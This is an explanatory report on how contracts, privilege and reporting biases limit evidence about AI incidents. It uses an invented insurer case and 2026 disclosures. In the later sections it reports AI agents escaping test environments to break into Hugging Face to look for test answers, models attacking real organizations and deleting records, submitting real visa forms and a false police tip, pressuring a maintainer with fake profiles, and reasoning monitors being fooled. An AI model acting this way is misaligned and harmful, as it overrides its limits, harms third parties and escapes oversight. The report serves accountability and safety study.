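# Building Evidence About AI Failures When Contracts and Incidents Are Confidential

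## Why evidence about AI failures is incomplete

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist or a chatbot giving a patient dangerous advice. Developers want to know why incidents happen so they can prevent more of them. Regulators and insurers want to know how often they happen, and injured people want to know who will pay. But contracts, court orders and secrecy rules keep most of the records they need private, so outsiders have only what appears in news stories, lawsuits and official reports.

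Two public collections gather much of that material. Editors at the nonprofit-run AI Incident Database write up publicly documented cases one at a time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that uses language models to find incidents in world news. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, warn that harms inside private organizations may be underrepresented, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that the incidents in the news are likely only a subset of those that occur. McGregor, who founded the database, had hoped that companies and governments would add their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes that eight years after he began, this has not happened in the way he hoped.

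### One invented failure and who holds the records

In this hypothetical case, a health insurer buys an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to decide claims for rehabilitation after surgery. The insurer is the deployer, the organization that puts the system to use. It bought the agent from a vendor, which built it on a language model from a third firm, the developer. (One firm can fill all three roles.) In March the vendor changes how the agent reads discharge forms. The agent then treats a blank field as proof that the patient has recovered, and it wrongly denies 400 claims in five weeks. Some patients pay for their own care and others go home early. A few appeal and win.

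Compensation, legal fees and a fine eventually come to $3 million. Who pays depends first on the contract between the health insurer and the vendor. Its liability cap, which limits how much one party can owe the other, holds the vendor's share to one year's fees, $500,000. The vendor also gave an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from stated claims, but it covers only copyright suits, not suits by patients, so the health insurer pays most of the bill. Few outsiders will ever learn of the split, because the contract also has a non-disclosure clause, which forbids revealing the contract's terms or the agent's design and error rates.

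The vendor holds the agent's activity logs, the history of the March change and complaints from its other customers, so only the vendor could tell whether the same fault affected other customers. Its non-disclosure clauses with those customers prevent a public comparison, and it treats the logs as a trade secret. The health insurer has the claim files, denial letters and appeals. Medical-privacy law prevents it from releasing the files, and the non-disclosure clause prevents it from publishing the error rate.

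When a lawsuit looks likely, the health insurer's lawyers hire an engineer to find the cause of the failure. Her report is the fullest account of it that anyone will write. In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony. Legal privilege, which combines attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, keeps certain communications and documents out of discovery, so the lawyers arrange the engineer's work to give it the best chance of being privileged.

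The health insurer has its own liability insurer, which receives a notice of the loss and later records what it paid. The liability insurer can use that figure to set prices but has agreed not to publish it. Meanwhile, nine patients complain to the state's insurance regulator, which opens an examination and reads the claim files. State law in this example makes an examiner's working papers confidential, so the public sees at most a final order.

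One patient's family sues, and their complaint is public. In discovery, the health insurer hands over its claim files and appeal records, but the judge issues a protective order limiting who may read them. The two sides then settle before trial on terms that neither may disclose. Neither the order nor the settlement binds the reporter who covers the suit, but she has only the complaint, an interview with the family and a short company statement. She writes about one patient and "an algorithm", without mentioning the vendor, the March change or the other 399 claims.

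Court secrecy of this kind has plenty of precedent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, reports that product manufacturers have obtained broad protective orders and confidential settlements to keep defects from the public. It adds that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep less documentation, leaving no record to release, a loss not included in the invented case. McGregor sees the same incentive in AI companies. Because a written account of harm may be subject to discovery, the firms best able to understand a failure are also the most reluctant to write it down.

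In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth Group in federal court in Minnesota over nH Predict, an algorithm that they say the company used to cut off care (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). A judge did not order the company to turn over documents about the algorithm until March 2026, 28 months later, according to *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026). Discovery gives those documents to the plaintiffs, not to the public, and the claims about the algorithm remain allegations.

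Some of this secrecy has legitimate reasons. The claim files describe people's operations and diagnoses, and removing names may not be enough to protect them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from data that a firm has pseudonymized or aggregated. Anyone who knows which fields influence the agent's decisions could use that knowledge to file false claims. Firms also want to keep their designs and prices from rivals. And people describe their own mistakes more freely when nobody can use the description against them. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery, though the survey did not measure whether they actually did.

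Each of these reasons justifies withholding only part of a record. Privacy is a good reason to black out the patients' names but not to hide the number 400, yet a non-disclosure clause can cover both the names and the number.

### What counts as an incident

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Some definitions of "incident" include near misses and others don't, and this choice affects any count a good deal. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the safety incidents that staff reported had done no harm. Wei and Heim use "incident" to cover both harmful events and near misses.

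The two public collections treat near misses differently. Suppose a clerk at the invented insurer had noticed the odd denials and stopped the letters before they went out. The OECD requires actual harm for an "incident", so its monitor would class the event as a "hazard", one that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts an alleged "near harm event", so its editors could record the case. If the agent's own error check had blocked the letters instead, the editors would usually leave the case out. Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, which excludes a built-in safeguard that works as designed. Most statutes that require firms to report incidents set even narrower thresholds.

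The hypothetical failure could also be counted as one incident or as 400. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems how to count incidents when the same failure recurs or one model harms many people. The AI Incident Database lets editors treat a traceable series of events as one record, while a regulator that logs complaints by patient would have nine records. Both counts would be accurate, but a researcher who added either one to other counts without checking the unit would get a meaningless total.

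### Why a count of reports is not a failure rate

Even with the definition fixed, the number of reports in a collection mixes several quantities:

reports = incidents × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of incidents that end up in that collection. The number of incidents is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure, which is the amount of use during which incidents could have happened, such as claims decided or miles driven.

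Suppose that the invented agent decides a million claims in its first year, that each wrong denial counts as one incident, and that 5% of them come to public notice. The public sees 20 reports. The next year it sees 40. At least three different histories fit:

| | Claims decided | Wrong denials | Reporting rate | Reports | Wrong denials per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000,000 | 400 | 5% | 20 | 4 |
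| Year 2, if the agent got worse | 1,000,000 | 800 | 5% | 40 | 8 |
| Year 2, if people became more candid | 1,000,000 | 400 | 10% | 40 | 4 |
| Year 2, if use grew fourfold | 4,000,000 | 800 | 5% | 40 | 2 |

In the last row, the number of reports has doubled even though the agent has become twice as reliable. Knowing the number of claims helps, but estimating the failure rate also requires knowing what share of failures are reported. Forty reports over four million claims gives a rate of 0.1 per 10,000, when the true rate is 2 per 10,000.

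Real counts have the same ambiguity. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but AI use and press interest in AI were also growing. In a survey of business leaders in the same report, 8% of organizations reported AI incidents in each year, but the share of those organizations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. They may have had more failures or become better at noticing them.

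The share of AI failures that get reported can rise or fall over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, points out that public attention brings in more reports, while each incident may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The share also differs between firms. Vendors with mature disclosure programs are more visible than others in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of failures by AI agents, so ranking vendors by number of incidents would tend to penalize those that disclose more.

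Driverless cars in California offer a rare chance to check press-based incident counts against official records, because companies testing the cars must report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with entries in the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from the press, for January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the official reports reached 22. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.123, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), and shifting one by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation. For this technology, at least, the press-based count was a poor guide even to whether collisions were rising or falling.

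The mileage figures also let Abraham and colleagues calculate incident rates. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the raw count was flat, but the number of incidents per million miles fell. They take this as a sign that growing use, not growing danger, accounted for the incidents. This reading is plausible, but the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274), so the example shows how mileage data can be used more than it shows that the cars became safer.

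A denominator can also mislead when it covers the wrong group. Potter describes social media posts that attributed a 90% error rate to UnitedHealth's algorithm. According to Zachary, the plaintiffs in the suit allege that reviewers reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the figure cannot represent all denials, let alone all decisions.

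Other fields have these problems too. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the US Food and Drug Administration similarly warns that medical-device reports alone cannot be used to determine how often problems occur, partly because of under-reporting and missing data on device use. Reporting is more complete in some older fields. Wei and Heim note that one study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Analysts can use such a figure to estimate the total number of incidents from the number reported. Researchers can also estimate what is missing from less complete records, but they need at least some data that firms now keep private.

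### Learning and accountability

People collect incident records to learn what went wrong so that others can avoid it. They also collect them to hold whoever was responsible accountable, by making them correct the harm, pay for it or accept a penalty. Wei and Heim found that systems built to do both are rare, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. For example, few firms will voluntarily report their failures to an agency that can fine them for what they report.

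In the invented case, other insurers and vendors could prevent a repeat if they knew that a blank field had led the agent to assume recovery. They don't need the firms' names. The employee who approved the March change knows the most about it, and she will write most frankly if no court can use her words. Learning from the failure is therefore easier when the report hides identities, is shielded from lawsuits and has its technical content shared widely. The patients need nearly the opposite, because an anonymous account of a blank field is no use to them unless they can tie it to their insurer and show what the insurer knew and when.

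Accountability can prevent harm as well as satisfy the injured, so shielding reports does not always make people safer. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where firms had to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. The firms may have taken more care because they feared exposure, and shielding reports can weaken that pressure.

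Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two goals, one for voluntary, protected reports and the other for complaints that can lead to a regulator's audit. This removes the conflict within any single agency, but it doesn't settle who gets the best evidence, since both systems need the same honest account of the March change. The employee may never write that account unless the law protects it, but that protection would leave the patients' lawyers to reconstruct the cause from logs and testimony.

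## Incident databases and companies' own accounts

Anyone can submit a case, usually a news story, to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Editors review the submission and group all reports about one event into a single record, which lists the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in a copy of the database downloaded on 10 March 2025. Stanford HAI's count for 2025 suggests the total passed 1,200 before the end of the year.

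The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes public submissions and reviews them before publication. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) submitted a case to each database to see how the process worked. In May 2024 they counted 905 entries in AIAAIC and 657 in the AI Incident Database. AIAAIC's larger number partly reflects its wider scope. For example, it has an entry on scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions, a case that Agarwal and Nene place outside the OECD's definition of an incident. However, AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", which excludes failures that companies keep to themselves.

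The OECD's monitor took no public submissions when Agarwal and Nene examined it. Its coverage depends on which news outlets its language models search and what those outlets choose to report, not on the choices of individual volunteers.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses two classification schemes that researchers first developed for AI risks in general. One classifies causes by whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and when it happened. The other sorts harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The AI Incident Database hosts both MIT schemes and two others, one for types of harm and one for technical causes. In the scheme for technical causes, each label is marked "known" or "potential", because it is rarely clear from a news story why a system failed. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database,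 so a search by cause covers only part of it. The collections are also hard to merge. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC shared only six data fields.

### What reporters and volunteers notice

In Agarwal and Nene's 2024 data, four named submitters accounted for about half of all cases in the AI Incident Database. The Guardian supplied more reports than any other outlet, followed by The Verge and The New York Times. Nearly half of AIAAIC's entries concerned the United States.

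With so few contributors, one person's interests can create a misleading pattern in the data. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and warn that the cluster may exist because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of its importance. One prolific submitter told them the search for articles stopped when new ones added nothing or time ran out.

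Most of the harms in the database are ones that an ordinary person could see. A car that hits a parked fire engine leaves wreckage and witnesses, and anyone can take a screenshot of a chatbot's offensive reply. Richards and colleagues sorted the victims into overlapping groups and found members of the public in 39% of incidents, users of the product in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%. Large technology companies had developed or deployed the system in 35% of incidents. Tesla crashes alone accounted for 41 incidents.

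Reporters can find less evidence of failures in business software. In the invented insurance case, patients received ordinary denial letters with no sign that an AI agent had misread a blank field. A company that buys a faulty product can complain privately to the vendor, and its contract may forbid it to tell anyone else. When a firm uses a system only on its own staff or code, there may be no outsider to complain.

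Records of near misses are even scarcer. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. McGregor uses the term "incident analogues" for the user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws that many companies collect without calling them incidents or harms. These records could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, but companies keep them private.

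### Learning about responses instead of causes

McGregor modeled the AI Incident Database on aviation, where investigators publish detailed findings so the whole industry can avoid repeating a mistake. Richards and colleagues conclude that the database has not served that purpose, because the news stories it collects lack the technical detail an engineer would need. As an exception, they cite Carl Macrae, who in 2022 identified 24 distinct sources of risk from public accounts of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. He could do so because regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings.

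The database's editors tried to get the missing detail from the companies. Since 2023 they have tagged reports that contain a response, defined as a public, official acknowledgment from the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues examined all 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, and found that only five met the definition. None of the 163 seemed to have come directly from the company involved. All five responses promised improvement without giving enough detail for another developer to learn from. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Many of the remaining reports quoted a company answering a journalist. For example, when a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson replied that customers could adjust the model themselves.

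Richards and colleagues think the database is still useful for studying who demands an answer after a failure becomes public, who gives one and whether the law changes. Their fullest example is a New Jersey high school where fake nude images of female students circulated. The record covers the parents' letters, the school's reply, the police inquiry and the bills that state and federal lawmakers then proposed. They also offer tentative evidence that companies respond more seriously to other organizations than to users. Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month of harming an organization, but after the Tay episode it only wrote a blog post.

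The case histories are more convincing than the comparisons. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. Richards and colleagues explain that the responses in those cases came from victims, schools and legislators. The higher share therefore doesn't show that anonymous wrongdoing leads more companies to admit fault. Only 48 incidents had any response, so most of the comparisons rest on small groups. The database also wouldn't show a confidential settlement, so a company that paid its victims in full on condition of silence would look the same as one that ignored them.

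### Failures recorded inside a cloud service

Companies that run AI systems can count failures that journalists never hear about. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues of faults in live cloud services that provide generative AI. People, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the faults to the provider. Sidhu and colleagues take this as a sign of systematic gaps in automated monitoring.

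Outsiders cannot see the incident files, so they cannot check which faults engineers thought worth recording or whether someone else would classify them the same way. The percentage of recorded incidents that monitors caught also leaves out faults that nobody noticed, so it doesn't show how much the monitors miss overall. Suppose a provider records 1,000 incidents and its monitors catch 617 of them. If another 500 went unnoticed by both people and monitors, the monitors caught 41% of the total, not 62%. Unnoticed failures are probably more common when a system gives a plausible wrong answer than when it stops working. A monitor can easily detect that the insurer's agent has gone offline, but it may not flag a well-written letter that wrongly denies a claim.

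### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 two companies published separate accounts of the same failure. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that it had found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to a system of autonomous AI agents. Staff reconstructed the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events, but they did not know whose agents these were or which model ran them. They were still assessing whether the agents had reached any customer data.

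On 21 July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) explained that its models had been taking a test of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and that they had escaped the isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers. It also said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. Fortune (2026) noted that Hugging Face published a 23-page report a week later, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post. OpenAI's full technical report followed on 26 August.

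OpenAI's August report gives a different account of the discovery. It discloses that a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity on the company's internal network on 27 June, and that on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A second alert came on 5 July, when responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline and closed several gaps, and testing resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the public internet by another route, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The alert that led OpenAI to the cause came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

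OpenAI's July statement about its security team was accurate on the 19 July alert but left out the two earlier warnings. OpenAI may not have connected them to the breach by then. It concedes in the August report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Anyone who read only the July post would have given the company's monitoring more credit than it deserved.

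OpenAI still withheld some facts in August. It called one affected service "Organization 1" and did not name the research model that caused most of the damage. It is separately reviewing how its staff respond when models misbehave during training and testing. Some of the outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, assisted OpenAI's lawyers, which can put part of such work under legal privilege. OpenAI also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior and publish their own findings.

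This is nonetheless the best corroborated of the 2026 cases, because the victim, Hugging Face, had its own logs. When OpenAI's responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that OpenAI's server name had turned up in its own investigation. Hugging Face wrote its 16 July notice before it knew OpenAI was involved, but OpenAI later contributed to Hugging Face's longer report, which makes that report less independent.

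### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached by publication had noticed anything.

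Six weeks later Anthropic revised this account. It had found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Staff came across those transcripts in August while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further case of similar or greater severity.

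In July Anthropic wrote that one model had taken credentials from a company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In its September account, Anthropic added that the model had deleted records.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. By September it had tested that claim by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying case, carried on even when the evidence of a real target was clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

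In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped when it recognized that its target was real, but in most of the reruns that model continued the attack.

The company deserves credit for correcting itself, but these revisions also show how little a reader could have concluded from the first version. Even the larger search has a weakness, because it relied on AI to read the transcripts. Anthropic separately tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning to detect sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

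Anthropic has not named the affected organizations. It initially released only one transcript, lightly redacted, and said it was withholding the others to protect the victims. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. A follow-up letter says Anthropic's reply did not address the question about earlier warnings. Anthropic had said in July that neither firm knew of the configuration mistake, but staff could have seen strange traffic without knowing its cause. The question matters because, by OpenAI's account, its own staff had seen warnings weeks before they understood them.

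METR may be able to answer this question. Its agreement with Anthropic lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

### Visa applications and a false tip

On 9 October Anthropic published a further set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). They include models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic left out the organizations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

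Other sources supplied some of the missing details. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) identifies one of the websites as the State Department's. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic found them in a review of transcripts and told officials in early October. The department had processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

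The false tip began when Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form to say that it might have information about one of them. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected the tip in late September. The police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and criticized the delay. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers then found the tip in the website's records, labeled as spam, and confirmed that it had never been forwarded to them. This meant that someone outside Anthropic could confirm both the event and its small effect.

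Without Anthropic's review, the tip would probably have stayed in the spam folder, and no press-based database could have recorded it. In every case below except the Hugging Face breach, the company responsible noticed the failure first.

| Incident | First act | Who noticed first | First public account | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, that week | 16 July | 5 days |
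| Anthropic's first three cybersecurity-test incidents | April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic, August | 9 September | 7 to 8 months |
| Visa applications | May | Anthropic, by early October | 9 October | 4 to 5 months |
| False tip to police | 18 July | Anthropic, late September | 9 October | 12 weeks |

### A government tester's own incident

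On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a failure of its own, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. During a cybersecurity test in July, agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent reportedly tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. The disclosure came about a month after the test at most.

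The public did not have to wait for the model's developer to disclose the case, because the institute ran the test. Anthropic left the case out of its September assessment and promised to examine it separately. As a public body, the institute does not sell the model, but it has its own reputation to protect, and here it was reporting on the consequences of its own test.

### How far to trust a voluntary account

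A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, so its admission that its model broke into someone's system is good evidence that at least that much happened. Its assurance that nothing else happened is weaker evidence, because it depends on where staff looked and how well. Anthropic's first search, for example, found three incidents and missed a fourth. The company's explanation of a failure deserves the most caution in the early weeks, when it has investigated the least and has the strongest interest in having it judged minor.

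One company's disclosure can prompt others to check their own records. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, observe that after OpenAI's breach, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. The cluster of reports in the summer of 2026 is therefore due in good part to people searching old records. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more reports of unexpected or concerning behavior, according to Fortune. A developer that published nothing in those months may have had safer models or may not have searched its records.

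Readers can sometimes see that a company has left something out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that Anthropic redacted from one of its risk reports. Claude had read the passage, judged it important and concluded that the company could publish it in some form. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can demand an outside audit of such reports but had not done so. Outsiders could at least tell from the redaction that there was an incident to ask about, which they can't do when a company omits an incident altogether.

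Companies have a fair reason to leave out victims' names, since naming a victim can invite further attacks and bad publicity. But leaving out the name also prevents reporters from asking the victim whether the company has described the damage correctly. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police could confirm or dispute what the developers said about them, but the company whose records Claude deleted has not been able to do so publicly without identifying itself. Hugging Face's first notice and Anthropic's July account also omit how much the cleanup cost and who paid for it.

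All of these disclosures come from tests or internal use, where the organization running the model held most of the logs and didn't need a customer's permission to publish. Commercial use is harder to observe because the vendor may hold the logs and a contract may prevent publication, as in the invented insurance case. Matias and Zhang note that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trouble seeing incidents. They recommend collecting reports from every firm in the supply chain.

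## Interviews on how lawyers shape incident records

When a company publishes an account of an AI failure, it draws on an internal investigation that outsiders rarely see. Lawyers often direct these investigations and influence what investigators write down and who may read it. The best evidence of how they do this comes from cybersecurity, where lawyers have managed the response to break-ins for years. Outside lawyers directed 49% of the security firm CrowdStrike's investigations in 2020, according to a company report cited in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023).

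### How a report becomes privileged

An investigator's report can be legally privileged in two ways. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients for the purpose of legal advice. It extends to an outside expert if the lawyer needs the expert's help to give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. A judge can override this protection if the other side has a substantial need for the document and no reasonable way to get the same information elsewhere.

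Both protections depend on why the report was written. The health insurer in the invented case needs to know why its agent wrongly denied 400 claims to repair the agent, which is a business purpose. Its lawyers need the same information to prepare for lawsuits, which is a legal purpose. If patients ask for the report, a judge has to decide which purpose drove the engineer's work. Schwarcz and colleagues reviewed rulings on computer breaches and found that judges consider many circumstances and weigh them unpredictably.

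The insurer's claim is strongest if an outside law firm hires the engineer after the failure, under a contract that describes her work as help with legal advice. If she already worked for the insurer, a judge may decide that she was only doing her usual job. The lawyers must also direct her in practice. Judges have not been persuaded by contracts that merely add a phrase about the "direction of counsel" to an old description of services. Some have noted whether the money for the work came from the legal budget.

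Judges also look at what the report contains and who receives it. They tend to treat finding the cause and preventing a repeat as business work, and helping lawyers answer a regulator as legal work. A report that recommends repairs is therefore harder to protect, although some judges have protected such reports. Sending the engineer's report only to the law firm suggests a legal purpose. If the insurer then passes it to the staff who will fix the agent, a judge may conclude that it was meant to guide repairs from the start.

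Many courts apply attorney-client privilege only if legal advice was the predominant purpose of the communication. Most are more lenient about work product, and many ask whether the company would have produced much the same document if it had not expected a lawsuit.

A company can also lose, or "waive", protection by sharing the report. Showing it to any outsider can waive attorney-client privilege, while work-product protection usually survives unless the recipient is an adversary. Courts disagree about whether a company that gives a report to a regulator must also give it to people suing it. When Schwarcz and colleagues wrote, no court had directly ruled on whether sharing a report with a cyber insurer waives privilege.

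Disclosing a summary can expose the full report. In a 2023 case about a breach at American Medical Collection Agency, a judge held that disclosing a short forensic report had waived work-product protection for the longer one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*. This risk gives lawyers a reason to discourage detailed public accounts like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026.

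### Target and Capital One

After a 2013 breach, the retailer Target ran two investigations. Payment card rules required an independent one, and Target accepted that people suing it could obtain those findings. The other was for Target's lawyers, and in 2015 a federal court in Minnesota ruled that it was privileged.

The bank Capital One tried to protect a single investigation. In 2019 it discovered that someone had stolen the personal data of 100 million customers, and it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day. The bank and the law firm then signed a contract with the security company Mandiant that put its work under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to Debevoise first.

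These precautions failed, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the threat of litigation. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for nearly identical services, and had initially paid Mandiant from a budget for "business critical" expenses. The bank had also given the report to its board and dozens of technical employees.

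Later rulings have protected some documents and not others. Morrison Foerster reports that in 2024 a New Jersey court ordered disclosure of slides and a technical report about a breach at Samsung, but protected a memo containing the lawyers' own impressions. In 2025 a Florida court refused to protect reports whose main purpose was to meet regulatory obligations.

### Privilege covers the report, not the facts

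In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court distinguished between what a company tells its lawyer about an event, which it can refuse to reveal, and the underlying facts, which it can't withhold just because it told a lawyer about them. In the invented case, the patients' lawyers may never read the engineer's report, but they can still demand the agent's logs and question under oath the employee who approved the March change. If they ask her whether the agent treats a blank field as proof of recovery, she has to answer.

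But plaintiffs must first think to ask the question. Otherwise they must pay an expert to find in the logs what the engineer has already found. The court in the Capital One case noted that plaintiffs could obtain the bank's event logs and network diagrams, but such records need interpretation. One investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that some evidence of a breach may also no longer exist by the time a request has passed through the lawyers.

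Journalists and safety researchers are worse off than plaintiffs, because they have no right to discovery at all.

### What lawyers and investigators told interviewers

Schwarcz and colleagues based their findings on 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022. The interviewees were 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people in insurance and five others. They included staff from 70% of the law firms that had relationships with more than two cyber insurers. Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) drew on the same project in *Lessons Lost*, and the papers share three authors, so the two papers amount to one body of evidence.

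The researchers first asked in 29 interviews how insurers choose and pay investigators, and turned the answers into 12 general claims. They then invited practitioners to challenge the claims in an online workshop, and dropped one that several participants contradicted. The remaining 40 interviews, 23 of them with lawyers, dealt mainly with confidentiality. The lawyers indicated they would not join a workshop, so the researchers sent them a written summary for comment.

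None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to. One explained that plaintiffs fight hard to get a report, so it is easier to tell them "I'm sorry, we don't have one."

Three estimates suggest how rare the reports have become:

- One attorney said that about 75% of cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% now did not.
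- One investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".
- One of the largest US cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of its claims.

The attorney's and the investigator's estimates are impressions of their own work, and the insurer's figure covers a single company, so none of the three is an estimate for the whole industry. The insurer's figure also differs from the other two because it measures how often the insurer sees a report. An insurer may not see one because nobody wrote it or because the lawyers refused to share it.

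The interviews also suggest that the surviving reports are a biased sample. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the client was breached despite strong security. Several avoided one when the client had been careless or was likely to face a lawsuit. Suppose that careless and careful firms each suffer 50 breaches, and that lawyers allow reports on five of the breaches at careless firms and 20 of those at careful firms. Careless firms would then account for half of the breaches but only a fifth of the reports.

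When reports did get written, nearly all the lawyers helped with the drafting, and one gave investigators the rule "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a particular server described as vulnerable in the report. Many lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports. If an investigator lists nine repairs and the client makes three, a plaintiff in a later case can cite the six it didn't make.

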